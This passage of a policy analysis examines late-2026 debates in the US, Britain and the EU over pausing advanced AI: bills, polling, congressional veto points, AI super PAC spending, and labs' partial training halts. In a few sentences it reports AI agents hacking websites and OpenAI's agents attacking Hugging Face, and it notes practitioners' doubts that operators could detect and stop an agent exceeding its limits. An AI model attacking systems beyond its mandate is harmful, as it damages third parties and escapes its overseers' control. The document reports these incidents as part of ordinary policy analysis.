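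Some policymakers who do not support a pause also fear catastrophe. At the same roundtable, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone thought the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, told another hearing that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats the country faced, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

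Prominent Democrats have been reluctant to go as far as Sanders. In August, before he and Casar announced their bill, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported where nearly 20 possible 2028 presidential candidates stood on his call to halt AI. None endorsed it, and about half did not reply. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads the data-centre moratorium bill in the House, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, was the only one to answer directly: "A pause is fine — but then what?" He objected that a pause gives people more time but no plan for using it.

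These politicians' silence doesn't mean they oppose a pause. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suggested that they might be waiting for the midterm results. Politicians' positions on data centres had already changed quickly. When Sanders proposed a construction moratorium in late 2025, most Democrats whom reporters asked rejected it. By August 2026, candidates from both parties, including Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, were proposing state moratoriums.

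The second view, that government can manage the danger while development continues, underlies most of the bipartisan bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Another of these bills, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The senators cited swarms of AI agents hacking into websites when they asked congressional leaders for a vote in September. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, also proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have a federal standards agency develop ways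 to find and control AI agents, according to WLRN.

Sanders and Hawley agree that the labs can't be left to test themselves. They differ on whether the government could detect a dangerous system and stop it in time if labs kept working. The national security practitioners were not confident about this. When asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was set up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that respondents saw no institutions able to act on a warning sign. Supporters of audits can reply that Congress should create those institutions, as the bills propose, but supporters of a pause can answer that the labs may build something uncontrollable before the institutions are ready.

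Some proposals fall between the two positions. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe". In practice, his rule could stop releases as a pause would.

Trump has expressed the third view most forcefully. In his "hoax" post of 14 September, he grouped the idea that AI would destroy humanity with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, inviting his supporters to see the warnings as another attack by his political opponents. He also predicted that AI and data centres would do more for economic development than oil or the internet. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, but did not explain why they might do so. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused those raising the alarm of exaggerating the risks, according to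 Digi24, a Romanian news site. NOTUS notes that Trump has nevertheless signed an executive order adding limited oversight.

Distrust of the labs can also be a reason to regulate them, if policymakers think the companies exaggerate their own virtue. After visiting Silicon Valley, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed talk of ethical AI as "just whitewash". Policymakers who instead think the companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products may see no need for new rules.

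Some policymakers also object to a pause for reasons that have little to do with how large the danger is. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), an opinion article on the website of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering American innovation. More evidence of danger might not change the mind of a politician who thinks a halt can't work.

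### Britain and the European Union

British ministers have called superintelligence a serious possibility and answered questions about it by pointing to research. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd told Parliament that the government had to take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026, Lord Leong said some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged that many experts took the risk of losing control seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). All three referred to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies these risks.

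Some British parliamentarians want to go further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. All three ministerial answers came before the summer's incidents. By September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was among the leaders hurrying to work out a response, according to Digi24.

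European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen went further than the British ministers. Digi24, drawing on a Politico article, reports that in her annual address in September she joined the calls for a pause and invited the leading labs to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts. She reasoned that if the people building the technology were clear about the danger, governments should be too.

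It is unclear how much of a halt she wanted, because the executives whose calls she was joining had asked for a slower pace. She also spoke for a bloc that has almost no developers of the most capable models, so a pause would stop few European labs. The bloc had spent the previous year trying to catch up and planned to invest billions in computing power. A long pause could weaken the case for investing in that computing power, and European companies that hope to use better American models would have to wait for them.

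### Do politicians know what voters want?

Politicians who want to follow their voters have to estimate what those voters think. Social scientists call such an estimate a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. A legislator could privately favour a pause but oppose it in public because she wrongly thinks her constituents are against it.

In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron tested how accurately politicians estimate public opinion in their districts. In 2012 and 2014, they asked 3,765 state legislators and candidates for state legislatures what percentage of people in their district agreed with particular policies. The questions covered nine issues, including gun control and same-sex marriage. The researchers compared the answers with their own estimates for each district, calculated from large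 surveys of voters.

Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than the surveys indicated, and Republicans made the larger errors. In an earlier analysis of the 2012 data, Broockman and Skovron put the average error among conservative politicians at more than 20 percentage points, compared with several points among liberals. They also found a gap between the estimates of Republicans and Democrats from the same district, which real differences between districts could not explain. One likely cause is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators, above all Republican ones, so politicians who treated those people as typical would misjudge their constituents.

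Congressional aides also misjudge public opinion. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior aides in 2016 to estimate their constituents' support for five policies: background checks for gun buyers, limits on carbon emissions, a higher minimum wage, infrastructure spending and repeal of Obama's health care law. About nine in ten underestimated support for background checks, including every Republican aide and more than 85% of the Democrats. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made less accurate estimates. Aides also tended to assume that constituents shared their opinions.

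Only 101 aides took part, about one in ten of those invited, and they may have differed from those who did not take part. The link with business groups is also only a correlation. An office may listen to business groups because its staff already think the district agrees with those groups.

### Disputes about the findings

Later studies also found that people who shape policy misjudge the public, but the studies differ on the direction of the error. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative voters were. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira (2024) studied people who influence policy without holding elected office, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. People of all views in this group overestimated how many others agreed with them, so their errors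 did not lean consistently to the right.

Another problem is that both American studies treat surveys as the true measure of opinion. In November 2016, a few months after the aides gave their estimates, Maine and Nevada held votes on background checks. National polls usually found support close to 90%, yet Maine's voters rejected the measure with about 48% in favour, and Nevada's approved it by less than one percentage point. An aide who had guessed that half of Maine's voters supported background checks would have been far from the survey figure but close to the actual vote. Opponents had campaigned against both measures, and voters were judging specific legal texts. But politicians also have to deal with campaigns and legal texts, so some of what looks like misperception may be a reasonable guess about how opinion would hold up in a campaign.

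### Are politicians likely to misjudge opinion on AI?

No published study appears to have asked legislators or their aides to estimate support for an AI pause. The earlier findings suggest that Republicans in particular would underestimate it. If people assume that others share their opinions, members who are enthusiastic about AI will expect their voters to be too. Republican voters are much less enthusiastic than Republican members. Most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their community, and Trump voters in Politico's poll were split over a pause. But this gap does not prove that members misjudge their voters. They may know what voters think and vote differently because of conviction, donors or loyalty to Trump.

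Policymakers' sources of information could also mislead them. Several of the national security practitioners complained that policymakers lacked technical expertise and depended on the industry for it. One wrote that this gave companies a chance to put profit ahead of the public interest, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Policymakers who learn about AI from companies may also pick up the companies' impression of what the public wants. By late 2026, though, legislators were also hearing from safety campaigners, worried lab employees and residents angry about data centres.

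Politicians' errors in estimating public opinion would be harder to measure on AI than on older issues, because support for a halt depends so heavily on the question asked. A guess of 45% would be far too low for Data for Progress's question, about right for Politico's, and far too high for a question that let voters choose mandatory standards instead. A fair test would give politicians the exact question voters answered, including the alternatives, and ask them to predict the result in their own district.

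Legislators may also be right about how much a pause matters to voters, which these studies did not measure. Before the midterms, few voters named AI among their most important issues. A member who believed that most constituents wanted a pause, but that hardly any would vote on it, would have been reading the polls correctly.

The midterms could lead legislators to make the opposite error and overestimate support for pausing AI itself, if they treat the 77% vote against data centres as a measure of it. Every poll taken that September found lower support for a pause.

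## What stops sympathetic policymakers from acting?

Very few members of Congress can get a vote on a bill to pause AI, though any member can introduce one. The bill must get past several veto points, stages at which one person or body can stop it. Some of the people at those points will change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. But even if every Democrat voted for a pause, the party would be four votes short of ending debate in the Senate and further short of overriding a veto by President Trump. Members who want AI rules also disagree about what should happen to state laws, and AI money has gone to candidates on both sides of the regulation debate.

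### Committees and the calendar

A new bill goes first to one or more committees that handle its subject. The chair decides which bills the committee takes up, and most bills get no further. The more subjects a bill touches, the more chairs can hold it up. A bill to suspend certain state AI laws went to twelve House committees in 2025 and has apparently not moved since, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket (*American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, 2025). Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill to assess AI systems had not had a floor debate by June 2026, according to another tracker, LegisLetter (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

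A single AI committee would reduce the number of chairs a bill's sponsors must persuade. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker of the House in January, had not ruled one out. But some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

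A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor. The Speaker largely controls the House's calendar, and the majority leader largely controls the Senate's. House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. However, they must usually wait until the bill has spent 30 House working days in committee, and members of the majority party who sign publicly defy their leaders.

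### September 2026

The congressional calendar was a major obstacle to passing AI bills in September 2026. Leaders of several labs called for a slower pace on 12 September, but the House was due to break at the end of the following week and return in early November, after the elections. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the break until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Johnson replied that Congress could not rush legislation, and the House left for the midterms without passing any of the bills.

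Johnson had political reasons to avoid a vote. Trump had just called the danger a hoax, so a vote would have forced Republicans to choose between their president and worried voters a few weeks before an election. But Johnson's objection was also partly right. Even the Democrats who wrote to him accepted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, and they had no bill that most members supported. Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence that same month. A few more days in Washington would hardly have been enough to write a workable pause, though Congress might have managed something narrower, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents.

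*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that members had become more willing to regulate AI within weeks but had no quick way to do it. The legislative procedure and the people in charge of it had not changed.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats held 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 on 4 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to run-offs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). In the Senate, Democrats and the independents who sit with them will have 56 of the 100 seats.

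The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

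A bill could still pass the House if 42 Democrats voted against it. The figures are a best case for a pause, because many Democrats have not supported one. For each Democrat who voted against ending debate or overriding a veto, one more Republican would have to vote for it.

The 60-vote requirement comes from the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets 41 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate. Senators once had to keep speaking to do this, but now they can simply object (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*).

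Michael Tomasky argues in *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* (The New Republic) that Democrats will almost never find four Republican senators to help them. Three might agree, but the fourth would hand Democrats their victory, and conservative donors would fund a challenger in that senator's next primary. He also thinks Democrats may need a fifth Republican because Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania is unreliable.

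Tomasky's rule has exceptions, even on subjects close to AI. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But Republicans still controlled the Senate then, and one of the bill's sponsors was a Republican. Senators could also vote for it without asking any lab to stop training a model.

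### Could Democrats abolish the filibuster?

The Senate could change the 60-vote rule with 51 votes, so Democrats could do it even if five of their own senators refused. Van Hollen wanted to abolish the rule. Truthdig's *Democrats and the Filibuster* reports that Schumer beat him by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December and has not committed himself, saying only that Democrats would discuss the matter "at great length".

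Abolishing the filibuster would get a bill through the Senate, but Trump could still veto it. Bill Shipley, a former Justice Department lawyer quoted in RedState's *DOJ Veteran Calls Schumer's Bluff on Ending the Filibuster* (2026), predicts that Democrats will keep the filibuster for this reason. He thinks they would be blamed for ending it and win only symbolic victories. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) says the change might have no effect until 2029, when Trump's term ends.

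Tomasky offers one reason abolition might matter sooner. If a bill is certain to pass, members of the other party may bargain for changes instead of simply opposing it, and some might then vote for the result. Winning over 11 Republican senators would take a great deal of such bargaining.

Democrats could instead use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass bills on taxes and spending with 51 votes. A ban on training would probably not qualify, because its main purpose is not budgetary. A tax on very large training runs might qualify, but Trump would have to sign that too.

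### Would Trump veto a pause?

Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. He seems to have meant AI in general, but a president who wants to encourage AI is unlikely to sign a bill that halts its most advanced form. Overriding his veto would take about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Democrats might still send him a pause bill they expect him to veto, to make him defend the veto to voters who fear AI.

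A sympathetic member of Congress could support a milder bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the framework's aims include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and respecting intellectual property. A bill with these aims has a better chance of becoming law, but it would do little for a member whose main fear is that labs will lose control of their models.

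### Competition for time

AI bills must also compete with Democrats' other promises. Their plan for the first 100 days includes reversing cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and restoring tax credits for private health insurance, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They also intend to investigate the Trump administration. In an interview quoted in CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, Jeffries warned that voters would be angry if Congress did nothing about affordability, healthcare and immigration, but he did not include AI among these issues.

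Casar wants AI to be a top priority, and some new members agree. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan by campaigning against data centres, has called for a pause on AI development. According to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring, Ro Khanna of California plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place, which would amount to a pause on one kind of AI. Lau and colleagues note that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus can help write bills but cannot schedule votes on them. It also aims to preserve American leadership in AI, so joining it does not commit a member to a pause.

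Members can sometimes save time by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass. In November, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. A proposal with the support of both leaders can move this way within weeks, but neither has supported adding a pause to such a bill.

### What would happen to state laws?

States have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. A member who wants strict rules for AI labs may still vote against a federal bill that would weaken the rules in her own state. Another member may support federal rules only if companies no longer have to follow a different set in each state.

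Some people on each side of the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws say they want safety. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but let states regulate matters such as fraud and children's online safety. He objects to the Frontier Act's three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a House plan with the same time limit.

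The Frontier Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, independent audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption" instead. Under her proposal, the federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him.

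Trahan's version might please Democrats from states with strict laws. But a bill that loses its Republican co-author in the House may struggle to win the support of four Republicans in the Senate. Disagreement over preemption could therefore defeat even a bill whose safety rules most members support. Sponsors of a pause would also have to say whether states could keep their own restrictions after the federal pause ended.

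Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The timing suggests the lawsuits had an effect, though businesses in Colorado may have wanted the change too. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws this way, but no court has settled the matter.

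### Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord

Voluntary arrangements give members of Congress a reason to put off a law. In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary process for labs to show the government their new models before release. The order also rules out compulsory licensing, which shows that Trump objects to it. Congress could still pass a licensing law, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, and a later president could revoke the order.

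The White House accord of 29 September covers some of what the bipartisan bills would require. Trump signed it with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditors would not break the law.

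A member who would rather not vote on AI can tell worried constituents that the companies have already acted by signing the accord. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. That is a reason not to wait for a voluntary arrangement to fail. After a December hearing about a security scandal involving Huang, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said his conduct showed that he could not be trusted to operate without regulation.

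The accord could also make a law easier to pass. It leaves room for future regulation, and companies that already pay for outside audits have less to lose if Congress requires them. This would help a bill like the Frontier Act much more than it would help a pause, because none of the companies agreed to stop training models.

### What AI money did in the midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026.

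Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stronger safeguards and spent more than $63 million by its own count. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker that counted only $79 million for all AI super PACs, less than these two figures combined, so the totals depend on which groups and kinds of spending a tracker includes.

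Neither network campaigned for a pause. Both promote AI, and Public First's candidates ran on audits, transparency and other rules that would let labs continue developing it. In December a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. Its budget was in the millions, while each network spent tens of millions on the elections.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

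The $8 million of attack advertising did not replace a supporter of AI regulation with an opponent, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Legislators elsewhere might still conclude that writing an AI law invites similar attacks. But two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won House seats with Public First's help. The contest also cost Leading the Future a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit.

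Both networks then became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The main exception came late, when groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in South Carolina to support the Republican senator Darline Graham, though NDTV Profit puts the figure at just over $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

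*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of Public First as saying Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". One race cannot prove that. Democrats won across the country that night, and the money probably came because Graham was already in trouble.

### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) won. Public First won 10 of 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when Bloomberg counted. Democrats have since won one of them, a Senate seat in Mississippi, according to Raw Story's *This fix would force Trump into a suicidal move* (2026), so Leading the Future's total can be no higher than 42.

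Leading the Future appears to have done much better, but it supported many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group chooses 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Before it spends anything, it can expect this many winners:

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.50 = 42.8

These odds are invented, but they show that a group could match Leading the Future's record without changing any result. A group that supported 17 candidates in evenly matched races would expect eight or nine to win, so 10 of 17 could be the better performance. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would have to compare close races where the groups spent heavily with similar races where they did not.

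The totals also don't distinguish the races where money was most likely to matter. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First group. Her win counts the same as one by a candidate who would have won easily without help.

A donor may have good reason to back a candidate who is certain to win, since the winner may later take the donor's calls, but this doesn't guarantee that the winner will side with the donor on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than AI money. That may be true of data centres, on which voters have punished the industry directly, but nobody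 has yet lost a seat in Congress for failing to support a pause.

### The advantage of defending the status quo

Money is more effective when spent on preventing change, because a bill to pause AI has to get through committee, the House floor, the Senate and the White House, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. If a bill had a 70% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, made much the same point after the election when he said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

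In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington around 2000 and interviewed people on the various sides. They chose the issues at random so that famous fights would not dominate. On most issues, policy stayed the same, and the side defending existing policy had a large advantage. The side with more money did not reliably win, partly because rich organisations often worked alongside poor ones on both sides. When policy did change, the change was often large.

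The AI industry has run into the same obstacle. Its supporters want Congress to override state AI laws, so in this case the status quo works against them. After a year of trying, they had an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no act of Congress.

If Congress passed a pause, its opponents might then have the harder task. For example, they would need to pass a new law to end Sanders's data-centre moratorium. The Sanders and Casar pause would end without another vote, so its supporters would have less of this advantage.

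### Fewer obstacles in Britain, different ones in Europe

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, because it controls most of the Commons' time and can limit debate. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but not stop them, and the monarch's approval is a formality. A British pause would therefore depend mainly on whether the prime minister and cabinet wanted one and could get their own MPs to vote for it. Other MPs have little power to act on their own. Alex Sobel's bill against superintelligence cannot pass unless ministers give it time, however many MPs support it.

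In the European Union, only the European Commission can formally propose most laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must then agree on a text. In the Council, most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A few large countries can therefore block a law together, though no single leader has a veto like Trump's.

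In September, Ursula von der Leyen called for a pause. She leads the European Commission, the only institution that could propose an EU law to impose one. Even with her support, a law could take years. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and the labs released several generations of models in that time.

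## Why do lab leaders who call for a slowdown keep building?

Few of the lab leaders who called for a slower pace in 2026 offered to stop training more powerful models. They wanted rules that would slow all the labs together, because a lab that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some of their work for weeks at a time. Commercial commitments, antitrust law and a belief that careful companies should lead the field give them reasons not to go further. Critics suspect the leaders want regulation because it would protect the companies already in front.

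### What the leaders asked for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would test models before release, and testing would be voluntary at first. Two weeks later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among its 1,324 signatories when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it. The letter's claims, as summarised by the think tank IFP, are that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to address them. The employees asked the US government to create that option through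 international coordination, so signing did not commit their employers to anything. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people in akrolsmir's first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) signed anonymously.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was now speeding up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models safer. But he added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

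His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman, who endorsed the essay along with Hassabis and Musk, also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He had already told his staff that week that rival labs might coordinate a voluntary pause, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be hard to reach. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the main exception, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over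 safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian news site.

By November the proposals were more detailed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He recommended that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Developers could relax these limits as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for government, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch.

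Anthropic and OpenAI both rejected a general halt. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Continuing to build therefore doesn't contradict what they asked for. It is harder to explain why companies that consider the current pace dangerous have not slowed down more on their own.

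### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September. He worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing to build a superintelligence that could kill everyone this decade, and said neither was acting responsibly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026). Two days later, researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind questioned how quickly labs were releasing models and asked for more openness about the risks.

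Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the risk above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% may stay because he believes he can reduce it from inside the company, or because he likes his job. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter because, according to NDTV, he left before his Anthropic shares were his to keep. It does not show that his estimate of the danger is correct.

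### What the labs halted

OpenAI halted parts of its work twice in the summer and autumn. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says it restarted the large run on 28 August, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

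In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it also abandoned a planned release of Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests (cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). Abandoning the release probably cost OpenAI sales. The cost of pausing training is harder to judge, because chips that are not training a model can serve customers. Siddiqui reported that demand for Astra was so high that month that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, though nothing shows that OpenAI paused training for that reason.

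Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. In a 31 August post, the company said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier forms of training for several weeks. It then postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay and that staff had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

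Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders can't check the delay. But it also notes that the company told investors in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic probably did postpone something, although it kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

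Each company could reverse these halts at any time. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards its models need, had made a firmer promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, even if its own safeguards fell short.

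### A game between two labs

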